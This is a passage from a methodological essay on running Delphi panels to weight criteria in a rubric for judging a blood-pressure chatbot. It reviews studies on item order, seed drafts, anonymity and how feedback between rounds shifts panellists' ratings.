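After reading the chatbot's answers, people added criteria but rarely changed the ones they had started with. Szymanski and colleagues attribute the additions partly to what the answers happened to contain. Some lay users and GPT-4o, for example, added a criterion about staying hydrated because an answer had mentioned it. The persistence of the first criteria matters more for a Delphi panel, because if people keep the criteria they start with, it is better that they write those criteria themselves.

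### The order of the items

The best evidence on the effects of list order comes from work on core outcome sets, which are agreed lists of what clinical trials of a treatment should measure. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to developing these sets, reports an argument that order should matter little in written surveys because people have more time to respond.

*Impact of question order on prioritisation of outcomes* (Brookes, Chalmers and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomised trial inside a postal Delphi on surgery for cancer of the oesophagus. Patients and health professionals rated the importance of 68 outcomes from 1 to 9. Half of them, chosen at random, received a survey that began with the 38 patient-reported outcomes, about quality of life after leaving hospital. The other half received one that began with the 30 clinical outcomes. 116 patients and 71 professionals replied.

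Patients who rated the patient-reported outcomes first typically marked 66% of them as essential (7 or higher). Patients who rated them after the clinical outcomes marked 90% as essential. Patients marked 97% of the clinical outcomes as essential in either order. Brookes and colleagues think that patients who had just given many high ratings tried to be consistent. Professionals seemed to do the opposite, marking more of the clinical outcomes as essential when these came last (78% against 67%), but that difference could be due to chance.

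The organisers kept an outcome for the next round if at least 70% of either patients or professionals rated it essential and fewer than 15% of that group gave it a 1, 2 or 3. For 16 of the 68 outcomes, one half of the participants met this rule and the other half didn't. Order doesn't explain all of that difference, because two halves that saw the same order would also disagree about outcomes close to the cut-off, and the trial had no such comparison. The jump in the patients' ratings is better evidence that order matters. Similar patterns appeared in the second round, when each participant saw the items in the same order as before.

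The order of the outcomes even affected who took part. Among professionals, 83% returned the survey that began with patient-reported outcomes, and 52% returned the one that began with clinical outcomes. Only the second group got a reminder, which raised its response rate to 65%.

Brookes and colleagues recommend randomising the order and combining the answers. In an online survey, the facilitator can shuffle the criteria separately for each panellist. Each person's ratings will still depend on what they saw first, but no criterion gets the favourable position every time. For the blood-pressure rubric, some panellists would see plain language before the emergency warning signs, and others would see it after.

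### The case for a seed draft

A ready list does have advantages. Homberg points out that it saves the panel work and can shorten the process, and allows eight to ten weeks for each round, so dropping the open one could save about two months. A draft also shows panellists what a usable item looks like, so they are less likely to stray from the topic and more likely to suggest items comparable to those already there. An open question might bring in items like "should be safe". A draft can also draw on published research and professional bodies' lists, which panellists might not remember.

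People who list their objectives from memory can miss many of them, including important ones. In one of the 2008 experiments by Bond and colleagues, 62 MBA students wrote down an average of 7.4 objectives for choosing a business school. They then ticked an average of 13.6 on a master list, of which 7.6 were new to their lists. About 71% had overlooked at least one of the objectives they later ranked among their top five. In another experiment, 28 students had a week to think about the summer internship they were about to choose, and still missed more than half of the objectives they later ticked.

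To check whether the internship students simply approved of whatever they saw, the researchers added a made-up objective, "allows me to mentor other employees", to the form on which the students rated importance. It averaged 2.9 out of 9. Objectives that the students had missed averaged 6.8, not far below the 7.4 for those they had thought of on their own. So a supplied list can remind people of things they care about, and a panel that refuses to look at one will probably leave out important criteria.

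A seed draft can reflect more than one person's views. The outcomes in the oesophageal cancer survey came from a literature review, a clinical audit and interviews with patients. A list like that deserves more weight than one three developers compiled from best practices they found online.

The results from the two sets of experiments by Bond and colleagues are consistent if timing explains the difference. People who saw four samples beforehand left more gaps, and seeing a long list afterwards helped people fill them. In their 2010 paper, they advise people to write their own objectives without help, then try to extend them, and consult a master list only at the end. In a group, each member should do this before any discussion.

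The way the facilitator asks for more greatly affects how much people add. The 2010 experiments included 295 MBA students who had listed about six objectives each. Students asked only to review their lists added 0.55 objectives on average. Those who first read that people usually miss more than half of their important objectives added 2.77, and those who were also asked for at least nine more added 4.87. Overall, the added objectives were as important to the students as their original ones.

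For the blood-pressure rubric, each clinician would write criteria and weights alone. They would then read that most people miss about half of the relevant criteria, and try to double their list. The facilitator would pool the results and send everyone a table showing where each submitted criterion ended up. Bond and colleagues recommend such a record for public decisions. It would let the pharmacist see that her question about painkillers had been absorbed into criterion C. The panel would see the colleague's original draft, without its weights, only after receiving the table, and would take from it whatever they had missed. Round two would present the criteria to each clinician in a different order.

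None of these studies tested the whole sequence, with experts writing a rubric or with anyone else, and it takes the panel more work than a seed draft does. A team with little time could use only the first step and have everyone write for ten minutes before opening the draft, as the teaching experts who tried MultEval did before building their shared list. A full pooled list may also be too long. Homberg cites advice that a round should take no more than 30 minutes. If rating the list would take longer, the panel can drop the weakest criteria in a quick first vote, so that the facilitator doesn't have to decide which ones to cut.

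## What anonymity removes and what it leaves in place

*Strategic equity compensation* (2026), a Delphi study of share awards for employees, asserts that anonymity in Delphi relieves the pressure to agree with authorities or with the majority. This is plausible for authorities but doubtful for the majority, because a panellist who receives a summary of everyone's ratings can see where the majority stands even if the summary contains no names.

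Suppose the head of a clinic drafts the blood-pressure rubric and gives criterion C, "asks which other medicines the patient takes", a weight of 5. The panel could end up near 5 because the clinicians find good reasons for it. It could also get there by any of these routes:

| Route | On the blood-pressure panel | If the panel is anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| The author's status | The nurse accepts 5 because the head of the clinic proposed it | Weaker, unless she knows or guesses whose number it is |
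| The cost of changing one's mind in public | The head has defended 5 in front of colleagues and doesn't want to back down | Weaker, if the head can change the rating privately |
| The visible majority | The pharmacist lowers her 9 because most of the others are near 5 | Unchanged, if the feedback shows the group's ratings |
| The text or number itself | The general practitioner starts from 5 and adjusts too little | Unchanged |

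Several of these can affect the same person, and the final rating doesn't reveal which of them did.

### Discussions with and without names

Comparing a Delphi panel with a committee meeting reveals little about the effect of anonymity, because the meeting also lacks the questionnaire, the separate rounds and the statistical summary. Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024) came much closer to isolating that effect in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other*. At a 2022 conference on uncertainty in AI, they randomly divided the submitted papers and their reviewers into two groups. Reviewers in both groups discussed each paper in a typed forum, but only one group could see each other's names.

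Rastogi and colleagues then looked at the papers that had both senior reviewers (mostly professors and professional researchers) and junior ones (students and postdocs), 242 in each condition. For each paper, they checked whose initial score was closest to the final decision. When reviewers could see names, senior reviewers were closest on 50% of papers and junior reviewers on 25%. Without names, the figures were 40% and 29%. The two groups tied on the remaining papers.

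This is decent evidence that names give senior people extra influence, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The named condition also had slightly more senior reviewers, which may explain a little of the difference. Senior reviewers still had more influence in the anonymous condition. That may be because their judgment was better, but status may also have played a part, since the meta-reviewers, who oversaw the discussions much as journal editors do, could see the names in both conditions.

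Junior reviewers posted about as often whether or not they were anonymous, while senior reviewers posted more when anonymous. In a survey afterwards, reviewers in the anonymous condition reported feeling no more comfortable about disagreeing. So anonymity didn't work by encouraging junior reviewers to speak up. Perhaps it worked because readers gave a professor's comments less weight when they didn't know a professor had written them.

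People probably change their minds more easily without an audience, since a panellist who moves a weight from 9 to 7 in a private questionnaire doesn't have to explain the change to colleagues. The trial did not examine this.

Experiments with brainstorming software suggest that anonymity also makes people more critical. In *The effects of anonymity on GDSS group process with an idea-generating task*, Jessup, Connolly and Galegher found that anonymous group members wrote more comments and probed ideas harder than named members did. This should help a panel find faults in a draft. But the anonymous members were also more likely to embellish ideas that others had proposed, so a panel might elaborate on the draft's criteria when it should be replacing them.

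Postmes and Lea's meta-analysis of nine experiments found that anonymity increased the number of remarks, especially critical ones, but had no significant overall effect on the number of ideas or the quality of decisions. Hayne, Pollard and Rice (2003) summarise the meta-analysis in *Identification of Comment Authorship in Anonymous Group Support Systems*.

### Pressure from an unnamed majority

*Improving the Delphi process* (Bolger and Wright, 2011) reviewed research in social psychology and concluded that two kinds of pressure towards consensus remain in Delphi. Normative pressure comes from wanting to fit in, and informational pressure comes from treating other people's opinions as evidence.

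Normative pressure can persist on an anonymous panel because people may dislike being the outlier even when nobody knows who held out. The classical procedure also asks panelists with extreme ratings to explain their ratings, so agreeing saves work.

Yielding to informational pressure is often reasonable. If four colleagues rate criterion C well below the pharmacist's 9, they may know something she doesn't. But Bolger and Wright worry that the consensus strongly influences the outcome even when a minority has a valid point. They argue that Delphi improves on the first answers only if the people furthest from the truth move more than those closer to it. Moving everyone towards the middle has this effect only when the middle is roughly right.

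A seed draft makes the majority look better informed than it is. If all four colleagues read the draft before giving ratings near 5, their ratings are not independent. The pharmacist sees a median of 5 and can't tell how much of it comes from the head's original number. The draft can therefore influence her through the feedback even if she has never read it.

Bolger and Wright also warn that panellists may read confidence as a sign of status, although it may be a poor guide to expertise. One anonymous panellist might write, "Any competent clinician knows that C is a minor point," and another, "I may be wrong, but ibuprofen can raise blood pressure." The first sounds more senior, even though the second gives the useful fact.

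Some pressure works against agreement. Bolger and Wright cite experiments with advisers in which people usually overvalued their own opinion and changed it too little. So a drafter may cling to a rubric weight even when anonymity removes the need to save face. Bolger and Wright say that getting people more involved and motivated can reduce this bias. They also propose collecting detailed reasoning and circulating it as feedback, in a way that makes everyone consider each argument properly, to help panellists judge which way to move.

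### Who changes their answers

An early experiment shows how strongly answers can shift when people see only the group's numbers. Mulgrave and Ducanis (1975), in *The Delphi Method: Techniques and Applications*, started from Helmer's claim that Delphi reduces "the bandwagon effect of majority opinion" and asked whether dogmatic people would resist changing their answers. Their panel was 98 graduate students in an educational psychology class, most of them schoolteachers, who had filled in a dogmatism questionnaire on the first day.

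Over three rounds, the students answered questions about almanac facts, such as the number of farms in the United States, and about schools, a subject on which they counted as experts. They also predicted what certain American values would be in 1980 and said what those values should be. Before rounds two and three, each student saw the group's median, the range of the middle half of the answers, and their own previous answer, but no names or arguments.

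The table gives the percentage of students who changed their answers in round two, for the most dogmatic 27% of the class and the least dogmatic 27% (about 26 students each). "Inside" and "outside" mean inside or outside the middle half of the answers.

| Kind of question | Most dogmatic, inside | Most dogmatic, outside | Least dogmatic, inside | Least dogmatic, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almanac facts | 29.5 | 76.2 | 13.6 | 63.1 |
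| Schools | 20.3 | 64.7 | 6.1 | 54.0 |
| What values will be | 13.4 | 74.8 | 4.5 | 50.8 |
| What values should be | 12.8 | 71.9 | 7.2 | 59.3 |

For every kind of question, students whose answers fell outside the middle half changed them far more often than students inside it. Fewer people changed their answers in round three, but the pattern was the same, with between 6% and 29% of those outside changing, against 2% to 9% of those inside.

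The last row matters most for a rubric because deciding what values should be resembles deciding how much a criterion should count, and neither can be looked up. Students could learn little from a median about what the country ought to value, yet well over half of the students whose answers fell outside the middle half changed them after seeing it.

Mulgrave and Ducanis found, contrary to their prediction, that the dogmatic students changed their answers more than the others. Their explanation is that dogmatic people look for an authority and that these students, having no other, treated the median as one. In round two these students changed less on the questions where the researchers considered them expert, but that difference was not significant in round three. If the explanation is right, a panellist who would have deferred to the head of the clinic may, under anonymity, defer to the median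 instead, which the head's draft has already influenced.

No group in this experiment answered again without feedback, so people who changed unusual answers may have been correcting mistakes rather than responding to the feedback. The table counts all changes, whether or not they were towards the median. The significance tests counted each change separately, even though each student contributed many, so the difference between the groups is less certain than it looks.

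More recent panels show a weaker pull. *Nature and Predictors of Response Changes in Modified-Delphi Panels* analyses 1,846 pairs of answers from two online panels that held a discussion between their two rating rounds. Panellists moved towards the group's median in 28% of cases and away from it in 19%. People who see the majority's position don't necessarily adopt it, at least when they can also discuss the reasons.

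### The pull of a number without a name

A number can influence people even when they see no majority behind it and don't know who it came from. *Delphi Critique* (Sackman, 1975) describes a 1938 study in which Douglas McGregor asked 246 people to predict how many members the American Communist Party would have the following year. The middle half of their answers ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. McGregor then gave them membership figures for past years that were five times too high, and the middle half narrowed to between 160,000 and 180,000. People who received the true figures mostly predicted 33,000 to 38,000.

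Sackman compares this to the second round of a Delphi. The comparison is imperfect because McGregor's participants had good reason to trust what looked like official figures, so they were misinformed rather than anchored on a number that carries little information. But panellists may also treat a weight printed in a questionnaire as better founded than it is, and removing the author's name won't prevent that.

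Going first doesn't always bring influence. Rastogi and colleagues cite a 2023 randomised trial by Stelmakh and others, which tested whether conference reviewers follow whoever opens the discussion and found no evidence that they do. Reviewers normally write their own reviews before the discussion starts, which may have protected them from being swayed. This is another reason to have panellists write their own criteria and weights before they see a draft.

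### Guessing who wrote a comment

On a small panel, people may work out who wrote what. Hayne and colleagues had 124 MBA students discuss privacy and ethics at work using software that hid who wrote each comment. The students were in groups of three to five that had existed for about four months. Afterwards they tried to name each comment's author, leaving a blank if they were unsure. On average 60% of their guesses were right, compared with 35% expected by chance. Counting blanks as errors lowers the figure to 43%.

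People identified the writer most often when the comment was a joke, while longer or more vivid comments were no easier to attribute. Anonymity protects people better in larger groups. Hayne and Rice (1997), in *Attribution accuracy when using anonymity in group support systems*, studied seven groups of 13 to 26 people who had worked together for years. Only about 12% of guesses about who wrote a comment were right, roughly twice the rate expected by chance.

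Unlike Delphi panellists, the students were competing to guess correctly. But a rubric panel is often five or six colleagues with different specialties, which makes guessing easier. On the blood-pressure panel, everyone would suspect the pharmacist of writing the comment about ibuprofen. Wrong guesses can also do harm, because readers give a weak argument more weight if they think someone they respect wrote it. People seem to want to know who is speaking. In the laboratory groups described in *Anonymity and consensus in computer-supported group decision making* (2000), members who couldn't see names found other ways to label each other.

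A facilitator can make authors harder to identify by rewriting comments in a neutral style and removing jokes and references to their jobs. This also hides confident phrasing, but it gives the facilitator more control over what the panel reads. Removing a job title may remove useful information, since a claim about drug interactions deserves more weight if it comes from a pharmacist. Asking authors to approve the edited versions would at least catch distortions. Recruiting panellists from several clinics also makes authors harder to identify, without changing anyone's words.

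### Accountability for careless answers

Sackman objected that anonymity lets everyone avoid responsibility. Panellists don't have to answer for their ratings and can blame unnamed colleagues for results they dislike. The director can say that the opinion is the panel's. Sackman thought that experts who are "accountable to no one" and under pressure to answer complicated questions quickly would fall back on stereotypes.

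He offered his own answers as an example. As a panellist in a Delphi on home communication services, he was sent 207 questions and told they should take no more than an hour. He spent 65 minutes on them, about 19 seconds each, and told the director that he had no confidence in his answers. The length of the questionnaire explains this at least as well as anonymity does, because a named expert given an hour for 207 questions would also rush.

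Careless ratings are a particular problem when there is a seed draft. Accepting the weight given in the draft takes no thought, so panellists in a hurry will tend to leave it unchanged, and their inattention will look like support for the draft.

The best reply to Sackman is that a facilitator can require reasons without revealing names. Classical Delphi already does this with outliers, although Rowe and Wright note that many exercises, especially laboratory studies, drop this step. Sackman himself noticed that when only outliers are asked, those in the middle never have to justify their answers. On a rubric panel, someone who keeps the draft's weight of 5 should have to explain it, just as someone who proposes 9 does. They could describe a reply that the weight would help the judge score correctly, which would be harder to write without thinking than "seems about right".

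Written reasons can still be careless, and someone may need to ask for better ones. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* (2024), a guide to reporting consensus studies, acknowledges the loss of accountability under anonymity and describes a partial solution. An administrator can know who the panellists are, hide their identities from the other panellists and the researchers, and return empty or careless answers to the people who wrote them.

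### When the drafter runs the panel

In many teams, the person who drafted the rubric will also be the obvious choice to run the panel. Suppose the head of the clinic drafts the rubric, invites the five clinicians to rate it and collects their ratings. The clinicians don't see each other's names, but they know who invited them and probably whose draft they are reading. They read the pharmacist's objection without knowing that it comes from a pharmacist, while the head's authority still lends weight to the draft. This kind of anonymity could give the first proposal more influence.

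The clinicians may also worry that the head can see who gave which rating. A promise not to look would reassure them less than a system that prevents it. In *Expert Consensus Develops Multidisciplinary Pathway for Cancer Pain Management in Italy*, a 2026 Delphi study, the steering committee received only aggregate data, and no one on the research team could link an answer to a person. A clinic could do the same with a survey tool that hides identities from the head.

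Even when ratings are hidden, the head still decides what to ask, how to merge suggestions and which comments to send back. A head who honestly considers the pharmacist's point minor may shorten it to "one panellist preferred a higher weight" and leave out ibuprofen. This power is similar to that of MultEval's administrator, who can overrule a vote, but panellists are less likely to notice it because they never see the original comments.

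It is therefore better for someone with no stake in the draft to run the panel. A colleague from another department could do it, while the head joins as an ordinary panellist whose comments are unsigned like everyone else's. The panel should still see the draft only after writing its own criteria, and the facilitator should remove the head's name from it as well as the weights. A team that can't spare a separate facilitator can send out every comment, removing only details that identify its author, so that the drafter doesn't choose which objections the panel reads.

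The team should also record who could see what. ACCORD asks researchers to report to whom anonymity applied and how they protected it. If a report only calls the panel "anonymous", readers can't tell whether the person who wrote the draft could see who had objected to it.

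## How feedback between rounds moves ratings

On an anonymous panel, people can influence one another only through the feedback between rounds. As the pharmacist's case showed, that feedback can spread a seed draft's influence even to someone who hasn't read the draft. If a draft weight of 5 pulls ratings of 3, 4, 7, 8 and 9 one point closer to it, the median the facilitator sends out falls from 7 to 6.

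### What each kind of feedback shows

In the original worked example, the three doctors gave criterion C weights of 3, 4 and 8, the nurse gave it 7 and the pharmacist gave it 9. The facilitator could send the pharmacist any of the following.

| Feedback | What the pharmacist sees | What she can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Average | The median is 7 | She is above the middle |
| Full distribution | 3, 4, 7, 8, 9 | Three people rate C high and two rate it low |
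| Her own last answer | She gave a 9 | How far a new answer would depart from her old one |
| Subgroup averages | Doctors 5, nurse and pharmacist 8 | The split partly follows profession |
| Reasons | A question wastes time if the patient needs an ambulance | Why someone rates C low, which she can check or answer |

An average can hide a split. The mean of these five ratings is 6.2, which looks like mild support for C, although nobody rated it 5 or 6. Subgroup averages reveal more, but they can also expose individual ratings. If the average for a group of two is 8, the pharmacist, who gave a 9, can work out that the nurse gave a 7.

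Most Delphi panels receive statistics as feedback between rounds. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, which collects the findings of earlier reviews, cites one review in which 58.3% of the studies that described their feedback gave only statistics, 39.6% gave both statistics and comments, and 2.1% gave only comments.

### Panels that received false numbers

Organisers can falsify the feedback to test whether people follow it. If ratings move towards a made-up number, the panel's real opinions can't have caused the shift.

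The organisers of the transport-planning exercise described earlier tried this in the 1970s. A class of 21 transport planners rated the nine goals on a nine-point scale over four rounds, a task close to weighting the criteria in a rubric. After each round, the planners saw a histogram of everyone's ratings, with the mean. The organisers asked people far from the mean to explain their ratings, but they ran the first three rounds in a single two-hour session. The rush discouraged written reasons, so most of the feedback was numerical.

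After round one, the organisers altered the histogram for one goal, minimising construction and operating costs, so that its mean was well below the real one. They picked this goal because the planners already seemed to agree on it, and they expected the altered histogram to surprise the planners. A planner who disagreed could keep the same rating, raise it to pull the group back up, or lower it to move closer to the group, and a number of planners lowered theirs.

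The organisers then showed the class its real round-two ratings. These were higher than the false ones, so the group appeared to be moving back up. The organisers think this encouraged people to return to their first answers. They describe the round-three ratings as similar to those in round one, apart from a slight, lasting downward shift.

The lasting shift is weak evidence of a permanent effect. The goal's mean fell by 0.28 points, from 6.14 in round one to 5.86 in round four, but four of the eight goals with honest feedback rose or fell by at least as much. The temporary shift is more convincing, because ratings for this goal changed more between rounds one and two than ratings for any other goal.

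The recovery may also have been less complete than the organisers suggest. Their comparison of the histograms shows a change equivalent to eight people switching ratings between rounds one and two, and three between rounds two and three. Even if all three switched back, the round-three ratings would still differ from the round-one ratings by the equivalent of five people out of 21. Some of that difference may be ordinary narrowing, because ratings for most of the other goals also became less spread out.

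In a questionnaire at the end, the planners who had conformed most reported being less satisfied with the process and having more difficulty exchanging ideas through the feedback. The organisers worried that anonymity had let people conform in their answers while keeping their original views. In a rubric panel, panelists who did this might approve a weight and then object when the judge applied it.

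A 1977 doctoral thesis at Portland State University had a better comparison. Two groups of 30 US Air Force officers, all studying for an MBA, answered questions about 30 factual statements. Each group received false statistics on a different 15 of the statements, so for every statement there was one group that saw false figures and one that did not. The researcher ran a similar study about values with other officers.

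Across the two studies, the false statistics were highly effective at moving the officers' answers to the planted values, and more so with additional rounds. They also affected how much the answers converged and how stable they became. A panel's ratings can therefore settle around a number that none of its members proposed.

Knowledge of the subject doesn't reliably protect people from misleading feedback. In *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, Tolon (2005) asked people to estimate the areas of irregular shapes, a task for which they had more than enough mathematical training, then gave them a false group answer. Most moved towards it, and further rounds strengthened the effect. Their confidence mostly rose over the rounds, whereas the misled officers became less confident. A facilitator therefore can't tell from panellists' confidence whether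 the feedback has misled them.

### Why the effect faded in one study and grew in others

Repetition may explain why the planners recovered and the others didn't. The planners saw one false histogram and then a true one, so they could see that the class rated the goal higher than the false one had shown. If the officers received a new false figure before every round, nothing corrected the earlier ones, and each new figure moved their answers further. None of these experiments compared a single false summary with repeated ones, so this is a guess.

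The planners also differed from the officers in giving three sets of ratings within two hours, and they could probably remember their first answers. They were judging what mattered to them, while many of the officers were answering questions of fact. The type of question can't be the whole explanation, because the officers in the values study also moved towards the planted numbers.

Printing the draft's weights beside the criteria in every round may keep pulling panellists' ratings towards those weights, which is a reason not to repeat them. A panellist who sees a draft weight of 5 only once may drift back to their own view after seeing colleagues' ratings.

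An honest mistake could have the same effect as deliberate deception. If the facilitator copies the wrong median into the questionnaire, the panel may move towards it and appear to confirm it. Survey software that calculates the summaries reduces this risk. Sending panellists all the ratings instead of an average also lets them check that their own is included.

### How much honest numbers change

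In ordinary panels with honest feedback, most ratings don't change between rounds. *Consensus in the Delphi method* (Barrios, Guilera and colleagues, 2020) analysed five panels in which 628 mental-health professionals judged whether aspects of patients' functioning were relevant to assessing or treating schizophrenia. In the final round, each panellist saw their own earlier answer and the percentage of the panel that had called the item relevant. Panellists left 88.8% of about 107,600 answers unchanged.

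When at least 75% of a panel had called an item relevant, that percentage usually rose in the next round, and when fewer had, it usually fell. Barrios and colleagues conclude that people move towards a majority only when it is strong.

The averages they report for those strong majorities imply that panellists reversed nearly half of the answers that had gone against the majority and about 4% of those that had agreed with it. Feedback may not have caused all of this difference. A careless answer is more likely to conflict with a large majority than to match it, and people may correct careless answers when asked again. The instructions also called for a list as short as possible, which could explain why weakly supported items lost ground. No panel answered a second time without feedback, so the study can't separate these causes.

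Some surveys show feedback immediately, which makes the earliest answers more visible. In *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus*, Quirke, Battin and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 222 parents, health workers and researchers to a three-round Delphi or a "real-time" version. Participants rated possible outcomes to measure in trials of treatments for neonatal encephalopathy, a disorder of brain function in newborns. In the real-time version, each person rated an outcome and then saw graphs of how the different groups had rated it. The organisers recruited 17 people early so that the graphs would not be empty.

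Among people who changed their ratings in the real-time survey, later participants moved closer to the final group average than earlier ones. Early answers could therefore act a little like a seed draft for later participants. Part of this difference is expected, because later participants saw averages that included more of the final answers. The difference also involves few ratings, because people who joined after the first 17 left 86% of theirs unchanged.

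In the real-time survey, 83% of participants finished, compared with 54% who completed all three rounds of the other version. A rubric team could reasonably use the real-time format if panellists have to enter their own rating before seeing anyone else's, as they did in this study.

### Reminding people of their last answer

Many facilitators also remind panellists how they voted last time. Meijering and Tobi (2018), in *The effects of feeding back experts' own initial ratings in Delphi studies*, tested this in a real Delphi study by randomly including or leaving out each expert's own rating. Experts who didn't see it changed their answers more often and seemed to move further towards the group. Agreement rose by similar amounts in both conditions.

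The reminder may have helped people hold on to a considered view. But some of the extra changes may have been accidental, because an expert who has forgotten giving an 8 might give a 7 without changing their mind. For the same reason, an unusually high or low rating will tend to be less extreme the second time.

The facilitator of a rubric panel should remind panellists of the weights they recorded before seeing the draft rubric. If a pharmacist recorded a 9 before seeing the draft, showing her the 9 helps her resist both the draft and the majority. But if the draft had already moved her to a 6 when she first answered, showing her the 6 helps preserve the draft's influence.

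### Showing each group's ratings separately

When a panel includes different kinds of people, the organizers must also choose whether to summarize ratings by group or for the whole panel. Suppose 12 clinicians give criterion D, plain language, an average weight of 3, and three patients give it an average of 9. The combined average is 4.2, which could look like general indifference. *The COMET Handbook* warns that a combined summary hides such differences and depends on how many people each group contributes.

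The facilitator can show panellists only their own group's average, or every group's average separately. *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2016) compared these options in three Delphis on surgery. Patients and health professionals rated how essential each item was, from 1 to 9. Before the second round, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see either only their own group's summary or both groups' summaries.

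The type of feedback made little difference to how often people changed their ratings or by how much, but it did affect whether patients and professionals kept the same items. The rule for keeping an item was the same as in the trial of question order described earlier, applied to each group separately. The percentages below show how often the two groups agreed on whether to keep or drop an item.

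| Type of surgery | People in round two | Agreement after seeing own group only | Agreement after seeing both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer | 164 | 65% | 74% |
| Breast reconstruction | 259 | 82% | 94% |
| Oesophageal cancer | 252 | 65% | 78% |

These differences are fairly consistent but involve few items. In the breast study, the gap of 12 percentage points comes from four items out of 34. The oesophageal figures are harder to compare because one is based on 29 items and the other on 51. The average ratings of items that everyone saw are better evidence. In the breast and oesophageal studies, patients' and professionals' averages were clearly closer together among people who had seen both groups' summaries. In the colorectal study, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

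Closer agreement could mean one group was deferring to the other. In round one of the colorectal study, patients rated passing blood 7 on average, while professionals rated it 5. In round two, 79% of patients who saw only other patients' ratings considered it essential, compared with 55% of those who also saw professionals' ratings. The patients received numbers without explanations, so they may have assumed the professionals knew better.

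Not every item fitted this pattern. Professionals had rated "number of lymph nodes removed" higher than patients had, yet patients who saw the professionals' average were less likely to call it essential than those who did not (56% against 74%). Chance may explain some of these differences, because each figure is based on only about 40 patients.

*A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies* (MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues) found no meaningful differences between the three in a similar Delphi on prostate cancer. In the second round, 109 patients and 49 professionals rated 79 outcomes after seeing their own group's ratings, both groups' ratings separately, or everyone's ratings combined. In round one, patients and professionals in each arm of the trial had already agreed on 84% to 91% of the outcomes, and these figures barely changed.

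In one comparison in that trial, the spread of ratings fell slightly more among people who saw only their own group's figures than among those who saw the combined figures. The difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.046), but MacLennan and colleagues did not think it mattered. They suggest that feedback can change little when people already agree. But in the breast-reconstruction study, patients and professionals also agreed at the start, and separate feedback still seemed to help. The prostate trial may simply have been too small, with only about 15 professionals receiving each kind of feedback.

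MacLennan and colleagues also asked people why they had changed a rating. Of the 110 who answered, 51% mentioned having time to reflect and 33% mentioned other people's ratings. People may not always notice or admit that others influenced them, but these answers suggest that some ratings would change even if the facilitator sent no feedback.

Seeing another group's ratings can also prompt people to consider what matters to someone else. Fish, MacLennan and colleagues identify this kind of thinking as an important reason for score changes in three cancer Delphis, in *'Vicarious thinking' was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*. A clinician who sees that patients give plain language a 9 might realise that some of them can't follow the chatbot's replies. That would be a good reason to give plain language more weight, whereas seeing only a combined average of 4.2 probably wouldn't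 change the clinician's rating.

### Numbers compared with reasons

Panellists who receive only numerical feedback can see that others disagree, but not whether those others have a good reason. Such feedback may be no better than none. Rowe and Wright describe experiments by Boje and Murnighan (1982) and by Parenté and colleagues (1984) that compared Delphi panels with people who answered the same questions again without feedback. In these experiments, the feedback was either unnecessary or made the answers worse.

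Rowe and Wright blame the thin feedback that most experiments provide, usually a mean or median with no arguments. In their 1996 experiment, some people made their forecasts again without feedback, others saw means and medians, and others saw reasons without averages. Accuracy improved most among people who saw reasons. They were less inclined to change their forecasts than the others, but their changes tended to bring them closer to the right answer, while the larger changes in the other two conditions did not.

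This result is encouraging for a panel that has to deal with a seed draft. Panellists can move towards a median without knowing the reasons behind it, but a reason moves them only if they find it at least somewhat persuasive. The draft's weight of 5 can pull the median down without any argument behind it, but it is harder for panellists to come up with a good argument for a 5 that the draft doesn't justify.

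Other experiments also suggest that feedback works better when it includes facts or reasons. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, had groups answer 20 general-knowledge questions and then revise their answers. Telling people which percentile their answer fell in worked no better than giving them the median and quartiles. Adding a relevant fact to the median and quartiles improved accuracy and led people to change more answers. In the blood-pressure example, the pharmacist's point that ibuprofen raises blood pressure is such a fact. Rowe and Wright also cite Best (1974), who found some evidence that people made more accurate judgments when they saw averages with reasons than when they saw averages alone.

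Showing a group statistics on its members' rankings can increase agreement but harm the group's decision. In an experiment with computer conferences, 24 groups of five professionals and managers discussed a complicated ranking problem. Some groups periodically saw tables of the average ranks and the degree of consensus. In groups without a leader, the tables slightly increased agreement. But they made it harder for groups to reach a decision better than the best one any member had made before the discussion. Members of these groups could talk to one another, so the result may not fully apply to Delphi.

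The case for reasons also has weak points. Boje and Murnighan's feedback included some written arguments but still didn't help. Rowe and Wright suspect that any feedback was unlikely to work with those participants and that task, but this is an explanation after the fact. Their own experiment used forecasts, which can be checked against what happens, but a weight for plain language has no correct value, so nobody can directly confirm that reasons improve weights in the same way.

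Meijering and Tobi (2016) found more mixed results in a trial with working experts, *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*. They gave some experts both statistics and reasons, and others only reasons. The two groups changed their opinions by similar amounts. In one of the questionnaire's two sections, agreement fell among experts who saw only reasons, while more experts dropped out of the group that also received statistics. Before the third round, the experts said they wanted both kinds of feedback but tended to find reasons somewhat more useful.

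The fall in agreement may reflect real disagreements that an average would have hidden, though a team that wants a quick consensus might see it as a failure. If two clinicians rated criterion C a 6 for opposite reasons, reading each other's explanations could move them to 4 and 8. The panel would agree less but understand the criterion better, and it might then decide to split C into two criteria.

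Asking for reasons also creates more work. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (2025) points out that researchers often don't analyse written comments systematically, which makes it hard to justify asking people to write them. With five clinicians and ten criteria, the facilitator may receive 50 explanations in each round. Panellists could save time by explaining only the weights they feel strongly about and those that match the draft.

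### What a rubric panel should see first

A rubric panel should see reasons before it sees any numbers. This goes slightly further than Rowe and Wright, who recommend sending the mean or median together with everyone's reasons. But the panellists who improved most in their experiment saw reasons without averages, so there is good cause to share reasons in a separate round first. Once panellists have seen that the median is 7, they can't read the arguments without knowing what the majority thinks.

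On the blood-pressure panel, the clinicians would weight the criteria privately, and the facilitator would then send out their reasons without the ratings. For criterion C, the clinicians would read the arguments about ambulances and painkillers. The facilitator should combine repeated arguments, because four similar comments in favour of C and one against would reveal the majority almost as clearly as a median would. Anyone who makes a factual claim should give a source if possible, so that colleagues don't have to judge the claim by how confident it sounds.

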